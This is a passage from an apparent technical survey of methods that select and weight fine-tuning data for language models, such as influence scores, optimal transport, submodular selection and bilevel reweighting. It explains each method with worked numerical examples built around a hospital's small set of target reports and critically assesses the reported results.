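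In another test, which used a smaller model to decide which words in a text belong to a person's name, *Train on Validation* beat random selection but LESS did not.

These experiments used 1,024 target examples, about 25 times as many as the hospital has, so they do not show how the method works with a handful. The comparison also left out training directly on the target examples. That is a serious alternative with 1,024 of them, since the median task in Je and Raffel's experiments got about three-quarters of its gain from the first 500.

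The scores themselves may need fewer examples than that, because to first order they depend only on the direction of the average target gradient. Je and Raffel found a typical cosine similarity of about 0.21 between the gradients of two target examples. If that holds for the hospital's reports, the average gradient of 40 reports has a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with the average over an unlimited number of reports. With nine reports the similarity is about 0.84, and with one it is about 0.46. But the average mostly reflects what the reports have in common, such as the list format. If only one of the 40 reports describes a collapsed lung, it contributes a fortieth of the average, so pool examples that would help only with that report would get low scores.

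### Influence Distillation

Computing a gradient for every pool example takes about as much compute as training on the whole pool once. In *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) compute gradients for only about 2 per cent of the pool and estimate the rest.

They start from a more ambitious goal than ranking examples. They look for a weight for every pool example such that one training step on the weighted pool lowers the target loss as much as possible. Their approximation is second-order, meaning that it also allows for the curvature of the loss. With w as the list of weights, they minimise

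−p·w + (η/2) wᵀQw

Here p lists the dot product of each pool gradient with the target gradient, and Q describes how the effects of pairs of pool examples interact. The problem has an exact solution, but its weights can be negative or very large, and in a small test they were useless after a single training step. Nikdan and colleagues therefore require the weights to be non-negative, fix their sum, and add a penalty for uneven weights.

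In practice, the learning rate η is so small that they leave out the term with Q. Without that term, the solution gives weight only to the highest-scoring examples, and the strength of the penalty determines how many. The objective then reduces to the same first-order ranking that LESS uses, except that they rank the pool separately for each target example.

The method saves compute by calculating gradients for only 4,096 randomly chosen pool examples, called landmarks. Every example in the pool also gets an embedding that takes little compute and records how the output of the model's first few layers responds to small random changes in their weights. The method approximates each example's embedding as a weighted mixture of landmark embeddings, then applies the same weights to the landmarks' scores to estimate the example's score. For instance, if the weights are 0.6 on a landmark with a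 score of 0.5 and 0.4 on another with a score of 0.1, the estimated score is 0.34. Ordinary text embeddings predicted the gradients less well.

Nikdan and colleagues selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 and tested the result on six tasks, each with 8 to 500 target examples. The table shows gains in percentage points over 10,000 examples chosen at random. The last column covers only GSM8K, which had eight target examples.

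| Model | Influence Distillation, six tasks | Full dataset, six tasks | Influence Distillation, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +2.3 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.8 | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +6.5 | +7.0 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.9 |

The smaller Qwen model's 6.5-point gain comes almost entirely from one task, answering questions about Wikipedia passages, where its score rose from 16.5 to 54.4 and varied widely between runs. The average gain on the other five tasks was 0.2 points. With eight target examples, the method helped the two Llama models and slightly hurt the two Qwen models, which were already much better at the task. Selecting the data took about a third of the computation of a leading embedding-based method, not counting the warm-up.

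The method selects examples and assigns each a weight, but Nikdan and colleagues found that using the weights in training did not improve the results, so they weight the selected examples equally. This agrees with the evidence that flexible networks are affected more by which examples they train on than by how heavily each one is weighted. The weights also don't reliably capture small differences between examples, because they come from gradients estimated at one early stage of training.

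### Scoring by in-context learning

A still cheaper method avoids gradients in the scoring altogether. It rests on Bayes' rule, by which

p(z | x) / p(z) = p(x | z) / p(x)

The left side is how many times likelier the target outputs become after a learner sees the pool example, and the right side is how many times likelier the pool example's output becomes after the learner sees the target examples. The two sides are equal, so a learner that follows Bayes' rule gets the same ratio whichever it learns from first. *Train on Validation* relies on a similar symmetry, which holds only for small steps.

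Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, estimate the right side by putting target examples in the prompt:

score(x) = loss on x without target examples in the prompt − loss on x with them

If the model gives a pool example's one-token answer a probability of 0.2 on its own and 0.5 with target examples in the prompt, the score is ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92. An older method, RHO-Loss, gets the second probability by training a separate model on the target examples. Using a prompt instead cut the extra computation from about 10 per cent of the training time to 1.5 per cent.

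For each pool example, the prompt contains the three target examples with the most similar embeddings. Using one, five or ten gave worse results. During training, the scores in each batch are rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and each example's gradient is multiplied by its rescaled score.

Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two models gave answers closer to the reference answers. In supervised fine-tuning of four models on two datasets, their method beat unweighted training in 71 to 85 per cent of comparisons. It won 47 to 54 per cent of comparisons with RHO-Loss. It won slightly more than half of comparisons with LESS when both methods selected the top 5 per cent of the data. They trained each model once, so margins this small may be due to chance.

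Unlike Nikdan and colleagues, they found that weights were useful. Models trained without the lowest-scoring half, three-quarters or nine-tenths of the data did worse than the weighted version, though only slightly worse when three-quarters was discarded. The two findings are compatible, because their weights separated good data from bad across a whole dataset, while those of Nikdan and colleagues separated examples that were all in the top 5 per cent.

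The method depends on the model learning roughly the same thing from a prompt as it would from training, which isn't always true. Bornschein and colleagues tested an odd-or-even task on which fine-tuning worked but prompting barely helped. For a task like that, putting target examples in the prompt would hardly change the loss on any pool example, so the scores would be close to meaningless.

The symmetry is also imperfect in practice. A rival method reverses the roles, putting the pool example in the prompt and measuring the loss on target examples. For an ideal Bayesian learner, the two methods would agree if they used the same examples. In supervised fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues' method won 57 to 67 per cent of comparisons against the rival, although the two also differ in how many examples the prompt contains.

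### The limits of first-order scores

All these scores are circular, because they are meant to choose the training data but depend on the model's current weights, which depend on the data it has already trained on. A warm-up on random data gets around this, but the scores then estimate the value of adding an example to a random training set. A set of only top-scoring examples may be very different, which is why Jain and colleagues keep half of theirs random. Drift in the scores during training seems to be a smaller problem. Nikdan and colleagues found that gradient directions settle after the early steps, and Zhang and colleagues got only slightly better results by recomputing their scores several times during training.

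First-order scores also count duplicates twice. Suppose a model has one weight, θ, which starts at 0, and the loss on both the target and a pool example is ½(1 − θ)², so the starting loss is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.5, the formula predicts that a step on the pool example will lower the target loss by 0.5, and that a step on an identical copy will lower it by another 0.5, leaving a loss below zero. The first step actually lowers the loss by 0.375 and the second by 0.094, because the model has already learned most of what the copy could teach it. So the top 5 per cent of a real pool could be full of near-copies. The term with Q in Influence Distillation would allow for this, but the practical version leaves it out.

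Lower loss does not always bring higher accuracy. If training raises the probability of the correct answer to a yes-or-no question from 0.1 to 0.4, the loss falls from 2.30 to 0.92, but the model still gives the wrong answer. Xia and colleagues found that their models' accuracy did not always rise as the loss on the target examples fell, and they expect the mismatch to be worse for long answers. Jain and colleagues measured success by test loss, so their results do not show whether their models gave more correct answers. The hospital needs correct lists of findings, and a model can lower its loss by becoming more confident about the format of the lists without getting more of them right.

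Finally, these scores are different from classical influence functions, which come from statistics. An influence function estimates how the loss on z would change if a fully trained model had been trained with x counting slightly more, or without x. Up to a constant factor, it is

∇ℓ(θ, z) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, x)

where θ is the final set of weights and H, the Hessian, records how quickly each slope of the training loss changes as each weight moves. Suppose that, in the example with two weights, the training loss curves ten times as sharply along the second weight as along the first, with curvatures of 10 and 1. Candidate A then scores 3 × 2 / 1, or 6, and B scores 1 × 7 / 10, or 0.7. Sharp curvature means that the other training data keep the second weight close to its present value, so adding B could barely move it.

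Exact influence functions are infeasible to compute for Llama-2-7B, because the Hessian for its 135 million LoRA weights would have about 18 quadrillion entries. Influence functions also assume that training has settled at a minimum. Jain and colleagues prove that a variant of their score converges to the classical value when it has, but acknowledge that fine-tuning a large model is unlikely to reach a minimum. A high score from LESS therefore means that a training step on the example would have helped when LESS measured it. The score does not estimate how much worse the finished model would be without that example.

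## Choosing a subset that covers the target

Influence scores rank pool examples one at a time. The top of the ranking can still make a poor training set, because the highest-scoring examples may all resemble the same few target examples. Suppose there are two target examples, five pool examples and a budget of two, with these similarities:

| Pool example | Similarity to Target 1 | Similarity to Target 2 | Highest | Average |
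|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Ranking by highest similarity selects A and B, so no example in the training set has a similarity to Target 2 above 0.12. Selecting for each target example in turn gives A for Target 1 and D for Target 2.

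Ranking by average similarity selects D and B, which also serve both targets, but only because D slightly resembles Target 1. If that similarity were 0.20 instead of 0.40, D's average would fall to 0.50 and the rule would select A and B.

### Selection rules

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) separates two choices that most papers make together: how to represent examples and how to select from the resulting similarities. LESS, for instance, represents examples by their gradients and selects the ones with the highest scores.

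Round-robin selection works as follows:

1. Go through the target examples in order, and give each one the most similar pool example that is still available.
2. Remove that example from the pool.
3. Start again from the first target example, and repeat until the budget runs out.

With a budget of 13,500, round-robin would select about 338 pool examples for each of the hospital's 40 reports. A single report of a collapsed lung would get as many as any other, whereas LESS would average it with the other 39. A mislabelled report would also get about 338. Round-robin also doesn't filter out near-copies. If A, B and C are almost the same text, they will be the first three examples selected for Target 1.

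Optimal transport compares two sets of points by finding the cheapest way to move one onto the other. Imagine equal piles of sand on the target examples, weighing 1 kilogram in total, and equal holes at the selected pool examples that hold 1 kilogram in total. A plan specifies the amount γᵢⱼ that goes from pile i to hole j. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, the plan costs

Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ

The Wasserstein distance, W₁, is the lowest cost of any plan that empties every pile and fills every hole. For the toy table, distance is 1 minus similarity. If the selected examples are A and B, the lowest-cost plan moves Target 1's half-kilogram to A and Target 2's to B, for a cost of 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.465. For A and D, the cost is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.125, the lowest for any pair.

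A real pool has too many subsets to check them all this way. *TSDS* (Liu, Karbasi and Rekatsinas, 2024) makes the problem manageable by letting each pool example receive any amount of sand. Each target example would then send all its sand to its nearest neighbour, so the method adds a penalty for uneven plans. With this penalty, the best plan provably divides each target example's sand equally among its K nearest pool examples, where K depends on the strength of the penalty. The amount of sand a pool example receives becomes its probability of selection.

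Near-copies distort this plan. If 100 of the K neighbours are copies of one text, that text gets 100 times as much sand as any other. TSDS therefore estimates how crowded the pool is around each example. An example with no close neighbours has a density of 1, and one with two exact copies has a density of 3 and counts as a third of an example. If A, B and C are copies, and each target example may use neighbours that add up to one full example, then A, B and C each get a sixth of a kilogram from Target 1, and D gets all of Target 2's half-kilogram. The two largest amounts belong to D and one of the copies. Near-copies are common in web text. A study that Liu, Karbasi and Rekatsinas cite found that 14 to 52 per cent of the documents in several web collections were near-duplicates.

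Nayak and colleagues also propose unbalanced optimal transport. This rule sets how much sand each pool example should receive but penalises departures from that amount only weakly, with a hundredth of the weight it gives to spreading the sand smoothly. Each target example can therefore distribute its sand almost independently of the others, so in practice the transport rules work much like nearest-neighbour searches in which every target example has the same total weight. In their experiments, round-robin tended to do best with small budgets and the transport rules with larger ones, but this pattern did not hold for a second pool.

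### Penalising similar examples

A more direct approach scores the whole subset. Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, look for the subset S with the highest value of

f(S) = Σ relevance(x) − λ Σ similarity(x, x′)

The first sum adds up the relevance of each selected example, which is the sum of its influence scores over all the target examples. The second sum compares the gradients of every pair of selected examples, counting each pair in both orders. The positive number λ sets the size of the penalty for similarity within the subset.

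This function is submodular, which means that an example adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one. The algorithm starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the example with the largest gain, which is its relevance minus 2λ times its total similarity to the examples already selected. Suppose that λ is 0.1 and that A, B and C have a similarity of 0.99 to one another, 0.45 to D and 0.35 to E. D and E have a similarity of 0.60 to each other. The relevance of each example is twice its average in the table. The algorithm picks D, then B. For the third pick, A's gain is 1.05 − 0.2 × (0.45 + 0.99), or 0.76, and E's is 1.00 − 0.2 × (0.60 + 0.35), or 0.81. The algorithm therefore picks E, though it would have picked A without the similarity penalty.

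Zhao and colleagues used this rule to select 1,350 examples from a pool of 270,000. They also had a model write synthetic examples for parts of the target that the selected ones did not cover, but most of the improvement came from the selection. Their method beat LESS, and its lead grew as the budget shrank, which would make sense if copies waste more of a small budget. However, λ probably has to change with the budget, because the penalty adds up over all the examples selected so far while relevance stays the same. With the same λ, a penalty that is mild at 100 examples could outweigh relevance at 10,000.

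Covering the target is different from covering the pool. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) found that fine-tuning on the hardest examples often did no better than fine-tuning on a random sample, because the random sample better represented the range of inputs. Selecting from clusters of similar inputs did as well as random selection or better. Covering the pool in this way makes sense when everything in it is relevant, which isn't true of the hospital's pool.

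### Embeddings from the model itself

All these rules need similarities, and gradients are expensive to compute. RDS+, the method of Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, uses the pretrained model's internal numbers instead. The model reads a whole example, including the answer, and its last layer produces a list of numbers hᵢ, called a hidden state, at each token i. RDS+ averages these lists with weights that rise along the text:

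embedding = Σ wᵢhᵢ, with wᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + L)

L is the number of tokens, so a four-token text has weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens get more weight because a language model processes text from left to right, so only the later hidden states can reflect most of the text. RDS+ then selects examples round-robin by cosine similarity.

Ivison and colleagues compared several versions by choosing 10,000 examples from 200,000 for each of seven tests. The average score was 46.4 with the rising weights, 45.8 with equal weights and 45.4 with only the final token. Leaving out the answers lowered the score to 43.2, while leaving out the prompts lowered it only to 45.1. By their formulas, scoring the pool with LESS takes about 4.5 times as much computation. The model that computes the embeddings can be different from the one trained on the selected data.

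Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, argue that such embeddings are highly redundant, meaning that many of their numbers carry overlapping information. When they replaced every number in the pool's embeddings with +1 or −1, according to its sign, the selected data barely changed. A model trained on the new selection scored 87.72 per cent on school mathematics, compared with 87.64 before. This is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems, because with thousands of numbers per embedding, the signs alone are often enough to estimate the angle between two embeddings, even if none of the numbers repeats another.

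Their better remedy, whitening, subtracts the average embedding and rescales the rest so that every remaining direction varies equally and independently. For example, the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because they share a large first number. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

Shu and colleagues selected 70,000 examples from two million to train a model with 16 billion weights. The average score over four tests was 83.96 with whitening, 82.60 with RDS+, 82.58 with random selection and 83.25 with the whole pool. Whitening gained about 1.4 points over random selection, and RDS+ gained almost nothing. However, they describe matching the pool to the actual test questions, so the selected data may be tailored to those tests, and the result is weak evidence about selecting with a few target examples.

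### Two theorems

Nayak and colleagues interpret all these rules as ways of making the selected subset S close to the set of target examples, Q. Their first theorem relates that distance to the loss on a test set T. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

loss on T ≤ W₁(S, Q) + W₁(Q, T) + training loss on S + ζ√((2/c′) ln(1/δ)) + λ̃

where ζ = 1/√B + 2/√n + 1/√|T|, B is the budget, n is the number of target examples, |T| is the number of test examples and c′ is any constant below √2. The last term, λ̃, is the lowest combined loss on S, Q and T that training on any subset of size B could achieve, with the loss on Q counted twice.

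Selection can reduce the first distance directly. It cannot reduce the term with ζ, which comes from having finite samples, or the distance between the target examples and the test set, which is large if the 40 reports are unrepresentative. Selection also affects the training loss on S, because contradictory examples are hard to fit. If no subset of the pool teaches the required skill, λ̃ is large under any selection rule.

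The theorem's assumptions are far from ordinary fine-tuning. It requires a loss of the form |y − f(x)|^q that is convex and obeys the triangle inequality. Convexity requires q ≥ 1 and the triangle inequality requires q ≤ 1, so the theorem covers only the absolute error, whereas language models train on the log-loss.

The theorem also requires far more target examples than anyone in this situation has. The minimum is a constant times (1/δ)^(d′+2), where d′ is larger than the dimension of the data. With δ = 0.05 and only three dimensions, that is over 3 million times the constant. The target sets of Nayak and colleagues contained 8 to 81 examples. Even if the formula applied to the hospital, the term with ζ would be about 0.73 with 1,000 test reports and δ = 0.05, which is too large to be informative for a loss between 0 and 1.

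Their second theorem compares a random sample of size B with S*, the subset of that size closest to the target examples. With D as the pool, Δ as its diameter (the largest distance between two of its points) and d ≥ 3 as the number of dimensions,

loss after random selection − loss after selecting S* ≤ C · [C_d Δ B^(−1/d) + Δ√(ln(1/δ)/2B) + W₁(D, Q) + W₁(S*, Q)]

also with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The first two terms shrink as the budget grows, and so does the most that selection could gain over a random sample. An easier way to see why the advantage should shrink is that, once the budget equals the whole pool, every rule selects the same data.

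The proof has three steps. If two training sets are close, their gradients are close. If the loss is also strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least μ in every direction), the weights that minimize the loss on each set are close. If the test loss also changes smoothly with the weights, the two models' test losses are close. The constant C contains 1/μ, so the bound becomes useless as μ approaches zero.

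Neural network losses are not strongly convex. In LoRA, multiplying every number in B by some factor and dividing every number in A by the same factor leaves the product BA unchanged, so the loss stays constant as the factor varies. A strongly convex loss has no such flat paths and only one lowest point. A penalty on large weights would add some curvature, but Nayak and colleagues trained with that penalty set to zero.

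The rate is also too slow to explain much. The gradient representations have 8,192 dimensions, so raising the budget from 500 to 10,000 lowers B^(−1/d) by only 0.04 per cent. If the data effectively varied in only ten dimensions, the same increase would lower it by 26 per cent. The last two terms do not generally go to zero, and a falling upper limit does not prove that the advantage falls. The theorems give a reason for choosing a subset close to the target, but they do not predict how well this will work for a large language model.

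### Balance across skills

A model often has to learn several skills at once, and scores for different skills may be on different scales. Ivison and colleagues found that pool examples had consistently higher similarity scores for school mathematics problems than for open-ended requests, so averaging the scores over tasks would favour mathematics. When they selected 326,000 examples for seven tests together, choosing examples for each task in turn gave an average test score of 50.9, compared with 47.9 when they averaged the similarity scores.

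Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, found the same problem with influence scores. The scores for MMLU were much higher than those for logic puzzles, so LESS selected many examples for MMLU. The resulting models were still no better at MMLU than those trained on random data. Their method, BIDS, has two parts:

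1. For each target example, subtract the average of its scores over the pool and divide by their standard deviation, so that all target examples are on the same scale.
2. Repeatedly add the pool example whose score on some target example exceeds the selected set's average for that target example by the most.

In the toy table, BIDS would pick D first, because good matches for Target 2 are rarer and D stands out more after rescaling. It would then pick A, because the selected set is weakest on Target 1.

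With Llama-3-8B and 10 per cent of the pool, BIDS averaged 46.0 over seven tests, compared with 44.9 for random selection and 44.4 for LESS. About two-thirds of the gain over random selection came from one test of following precise instructions, where the score rose from 17.8 to 23.4. Dai and colleagues also report that BIDS with 15 per cent of the data and four training passes averaged 47.1, compared with 46.9 for one pass over the whole pool. That small lead comes from the same test, and the whole pool gave better results on five of the other six. BIDS was therefore more balanced mainly in that it improved one weak skill.

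### Robot demonstrations and threat intelligence

Which pool examples are similar depends on what one compares. To teach a robot to open a book, it helps to retrieve recordings that look alike. For stirring a bowl, recordings with similar motion are better, because similar-looking ones may show the robot putting something into a bowl. Kumar, Dass and colleagues (2025), in *COLLAGE*, retrieve a separate subset for each of four cues: appearance, motion, shape and the wording of the instruction. They then train a small policy on each subset and measure how much probability it gives to the actions in the target demonstrations. With S_f as the total log-probability for cue f, the weight of its subset is

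w_f = exp(S_f/τ) / Σ exp(S/τ)

where the sum covers all four cues. The final training run draws from each subset in proportion to its weight. The temperature τ matters a great deal, because S_f adds up over every step of the demonstrations. If two subsets differ by 20 and τ is 1, the better one gets practically all the weight, but if τ is 20 it gets only 2.7 times as much as the other.

Kumar and colleagues report a success rate 11.2 per cent higher than the best alternative on ten simulated tasks and 57.4 per cent higher on six real ones. These gains are relative, so a rise from 20 to about 31.5 per cent would be a 57.4 per cent gain. Testing each subset by training on it reflects the real goal more closely than any distance measure does, but it requires an extra training run for every cue.

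*Towards Efficient Threat Intelligence Instruction Tuning* (Tian, Li and colleagues, October 2026) applies optimal transport to the analysis of cyberattacks. A language model wrote 50,000 training examples from 3,406 entries in public security databases. A filter then ranked the examples by their style and by how well their claims matched the databases. Finally, a transport rule compared gradients and selected 2,500 examples, with weights fixed only on the target side.

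On multiple-choice security questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.3 per cent before fine-tuning, 64.4 with LESS, 65.5 with all 50,000 examples and 66.2 with the full method. Leaving out the transport step lowered the full method's score by 1.0 point, and leaving out the filter lowered it by 2.4. With Llama-3.1-8B, the drops were 1.3 and 6.1 points, so checking the quality of the examples mattered more than matching them to the target. Training Llama on 2,500 random examples cut its score from 54.0 to 16.8 per cent, although training on all 50,000 raised it to 57.5. Such a large drop suggests that the model stopped answering in the expected form, which makes the comparison with random selection hard to interpret.

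## Weights learned during fine-tuning

Influence scores and selection rules determine the training set before the main training run. Another approach weights the pool data and adjusts the weights during training to reduce the loss on the target examples. Wu's survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (October 2026) divides reweighting into example-level methods, which give every training example its own weight, and domain-level methods, which give one weight to each source of data. Selection is the special case of reweighting in which every weight is 0 or 1.

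### The two-level problem

Suppose the pool consists of m sources, and pᵢ is the weight on source i. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The inner level trains the model on the weighted pool:

θ*(p) = the weights θ that minimise Σᵢ pᵢ · (average loss on source i)

The outer level chooses p so that the trained model does well on the target examples:

minimise over p: (1/n) Σⱼ ℓ(θ*(p), zⱼ)

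An example-level method treats each pool example as a separate source. *ScaleBiO* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets the weights to pᵢ = e^(λᵢ)/Σe^λ, so they stay positive and sum to 1 whatever real values the λᵢ take.

Learned weights depend on what the model has already learned, unlike importance weights, which are ratios of two probabilities and do not depend on the model. Pan and colleagues found that the learned weights differed a lot between the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and less within a family.

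*ScaleBiO* also reports a test with GPT-2, a small language model, in which the pool was half Chinese and half English and the 1,000 target examples were 60 per cent Chinese. Importance weighting would reproduce the 6:4 mix, and the learned weights came close to it. In a similar test in *Select-then-differentiate* (2026), ScaleBiO came closest to 6:4, but another method with a different mix had a lower loss on the test data. The outer level selects weights that give a low loss, and weights can do that without matching the target's proportions.

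### Computing the outer gradient

Improving p requires the outer gradient, the rate at which the target loss changes as each weight increases. This gradient is hard to compute because changing a weight changes the whole training run.

One-step lookahead considers only the next training step. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018) estimates how much a small weight on each example in the batch would reduce the loss on a few trusted examples after one step. To first order, the reduction per unit of weight is the learning rate times the dot product of the example's gradient and the trusted examples' gradient, as with influence scores. In the earlier model with two weights, the target gradient is (3, 1) and candidates A and B have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 7). If a third candidate, C, has the gradient (−1, 0), the dot products are 6, 7 and −3. The method replaces the negative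 value with zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1, so A gets a weight of 0.46, B gets 0.54 and C gets zero.

Computing these weights directly takes a trial step, a pass over the trusted examples and a pass back through the trial step, which is about three times the work of ordinary training. The method also doesn't account for effects beyond the next step.

Differentiating through training accounts for every training step. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) describes an early demonstration in which a program started with ten blank images and adjusted every pixel until a network trained on them did better on 10,000 handwritten digits.

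The calculation needs a lot of memory because it works backwards through the training run and uses the model's state at every step. For the 135 million LoRA weights in the experiments of Xia and colleagues, one state (the weights and Adam's two running averages) takes about 1.6 gigabytes, so 1,024 steps would take 1.7 terabytes. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) save only some of the states and recreate the others by repeating parts of the training. Their method stores about k·log_k(T) states for T steps and runs the training 1 + log_k(T) times, where k is a number the user chooses. With 1,024 steps and k = 4, it stores 20 states, which take 32 gigabytes, and runs the training six times.

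They call the result a metagradient. With ordinary training settings, metagradients were often infinite, so they first had to find settings under which the trained model changes smoothly as the data change.

The penalty method of Pan and colleagues avoids differentiating through training by keeping two copies of the model. The pool copy trains on the weighted pool. The mixed copy trains on the target examples as well, with the pool loss multiplied by a large penalty, α. The outer gradient for source i is then

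α · (mixed copy's loss on source i − pool copy's loss on source i)

A source gains weight if training on the target examples lowers the model's loss on that source. *Train on Validation* uses nearly the same comparison to score individual examples. Pan and colleagues' method needs only ordinary gradients and saves memory by updating one randomly chosen block of each copy of the model at a time. They ran it on a model with 32 billion weights, where their versions of LESS and RHO-LOSS ran out of memory.

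Their guarantee assumes that the pool loss is strongly convex, so each p gives a single trained model. But for any p, a flexible network can fit every pool example almost perfectly in many ways, and these solutions can have very different target losses. *Select-then-differentiate* handles this by keeping the candidate model with the lowest target loss before updating the weights. With only a few target examples, this selection can also overfit.

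### How learned weights overfit

Suppose a model learns a single number with squared error loss, and the pool has two large groups with means 0 and 1. If the second group has weight v and the first has 1 − v, the inner level gives v. The hospital's five target examples have a variance of 1 and happen to average 0.8, so the outer level sets v to 0.8, whatever the true mean is.

The standard error of that average is 1/√5, or about 0.45. If the true mean is 0.3, five examples will average 0.8 or more about 13 per cent of the time. At an average of 0.8, the learned weights give a squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.04 for weighting the groups equally. More pool data would not reduce this error, because it comes from the five examples. Training on those examples alone would also give 0.8. The pool would help only if they averaged below 0 or above 1, because v can't leave that range.

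Engstrom and colleagues met the problem on a much larger scale. They gave each of 270,679 pool examples a count, the number of times it appears in the training set, and repeated these steps:

1. Train Gemma-2B, a small open model, on the current training set.
2. Compute, for every pool example, whether giving it slightly more weight 150 steps before the end of training would have lowered the target loss.
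3. For a random fifth of the pool, add one copy of each example that would have helped and remove one copy of each that would have hurt.

The counts were fitted to 57 target examples for MMLU and 23 for BIG-Bench Hard. Held-out loss improved at first, but the gap between it and the loss on the fitted examples widened with more rounds. TydiQA was left out because it had too few examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

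| Test | Whole pool | LESS | Metagradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 41.2 | 41.8 | 42.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 35.2 | 35.2 | 36.7 |

The BIG-Bench Hard test had 920 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the gain of 1.5 may be chance. The gain on MMLU is more reliable because that test had 18,721 questions. Metagradients did much better at choosing image-text pairs to train a model from scratch, beating the previous best method by about as much as that method had beaten randomly chosen data. The target sets there included more than a million labelled photographs from one collection alone.

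### Fewer weights, priors and early stopping

Having fewer weights limits how much noise they can fit. Suppose the model must learn ten averages from the five target examples. The target average has a total squared error of 10/5, or 2. With two sources and one weight per source, the model can only reach points on the line between the sources' means, so only the noise along that line matters, and it contributes 1/5, or 0.2. The drawback is that the true averages may lie far from the line. With a separate weight on each of 270,000 varied examples, the model could reach almost any point nearby, and the error would return to about 2.

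Pan and colleagues gave each of ten sources its own weight. Together, the sources held 2.4 million examples on mathematics, coding and general instructions. They drew 20,000 examples according to the weights and tested the fine-tuned models on GSM8K. The table shows their accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Equal weights | LESS | Learned source weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.6 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
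| Qwen-2-7B | 65.0 | 71.6 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.3 | 57.9 | 59.4 |

In all three cases, learning ten numbers worked better than scoring every example. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) again learns one weight per group of training examples, in a November 2026 experiment with Llama-3.2-1B.

Another way to reduce the number of free choices is to learn a rule for computing the weights. *Faster Meta Update Strategy for Noise-Robust Deep Learning* (2021) describes methods that do this with a network of one hidden layer. *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization* (2025) proposes a weighting model that takes a whole batch as input and adapts as the language model changes.

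A prior pulls the weights towards a default. In the two-group case, adding (v − 0.5)² to the outer loss moves the learned weight from 0.8 to 0.65 and halves its standard error to 0.22. It also biases the estimate towards 0.5, which hurts if the true mean is close to 0 or 1.

Early stopping has a similar effect. If v starts at 0.5 and each outer step closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 0.8, v is again about 0.65 after three steps. But choosing when to stop usually requires more labeled examples. Engstrom and colleagues held back 228 examples for MMLU, four times as many as they used to fit the counts, and 46 for BIG-Bench Hard, twice as many. The hospital would have to take its held-back examples from its 40 reports or fix the number of steps in advance.

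### Filter-then-Weight

Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-then-Weight*, an April 2026 paper, choose and weight examples at every training step. They look one step ahead, but judge the batch as a whole:

1. Draw four times as many pool examples as the batch will hold, and compute compressed gradients for them and for a few target examples.
2. Average the target gradients and rescale the result by Adam's step sizes from the previous step.
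3. Pick the pool example whose gradient has the largest dot product with this target, subtract its gradient from the target, and repeat with the remainder until the batch is full.
4. Find the non-negative weights that bring the batch's combined gradient as close as possible to the original target from step 2, with a small penalty on large weights.
5. Update the model with the weighted gradient.

Suppose the batch holds two examples and the candidates are A, B and an exact copy of B, with the same gradients as before. Ranking by dot product would pick B and its copy. In step 3, the method picks B first and subtracts (0, 7) from (3, 1), leaving (3, −6). The copy's dot product with this remainder is −42 and A's is 6, so the method picks A next. Ignoring the small penalty, step 4 gives A a weight of 1.5 and B a weight of 1/7, and the combined gradient is exactly (3, 1).

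The experiments used two small models and the pool of about 270,000 examples that LESS used. With every selection method, the models trained on 5 per cent of the pool. The baselines included GRAD-MATCH, which recomputes the weights each time it adds an example, and a version of LESS that scores examples during training. The table gives scores at the end of training.

| Test and model | Before | Whole pool | LESS | GRAD-MATCH | Filter-then-Weight |
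|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B | 28.1 | 28.7 | 29.7 | 28.8 | 30.9 |
| MMLU, Qwen3-0.6B | 45.9 | 46.6 | 46.0 | 45.0 | 46.2 |
| TydiQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 12.7 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| TydiQA, Qwen3-0.6B | 20.9 | 41.1 | 43.6 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

Filter-then-Weight beat LESS by 0.3 to 1.8 points in all four cases. On TydiQA with Llama, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across runs, which is larger than its lead.

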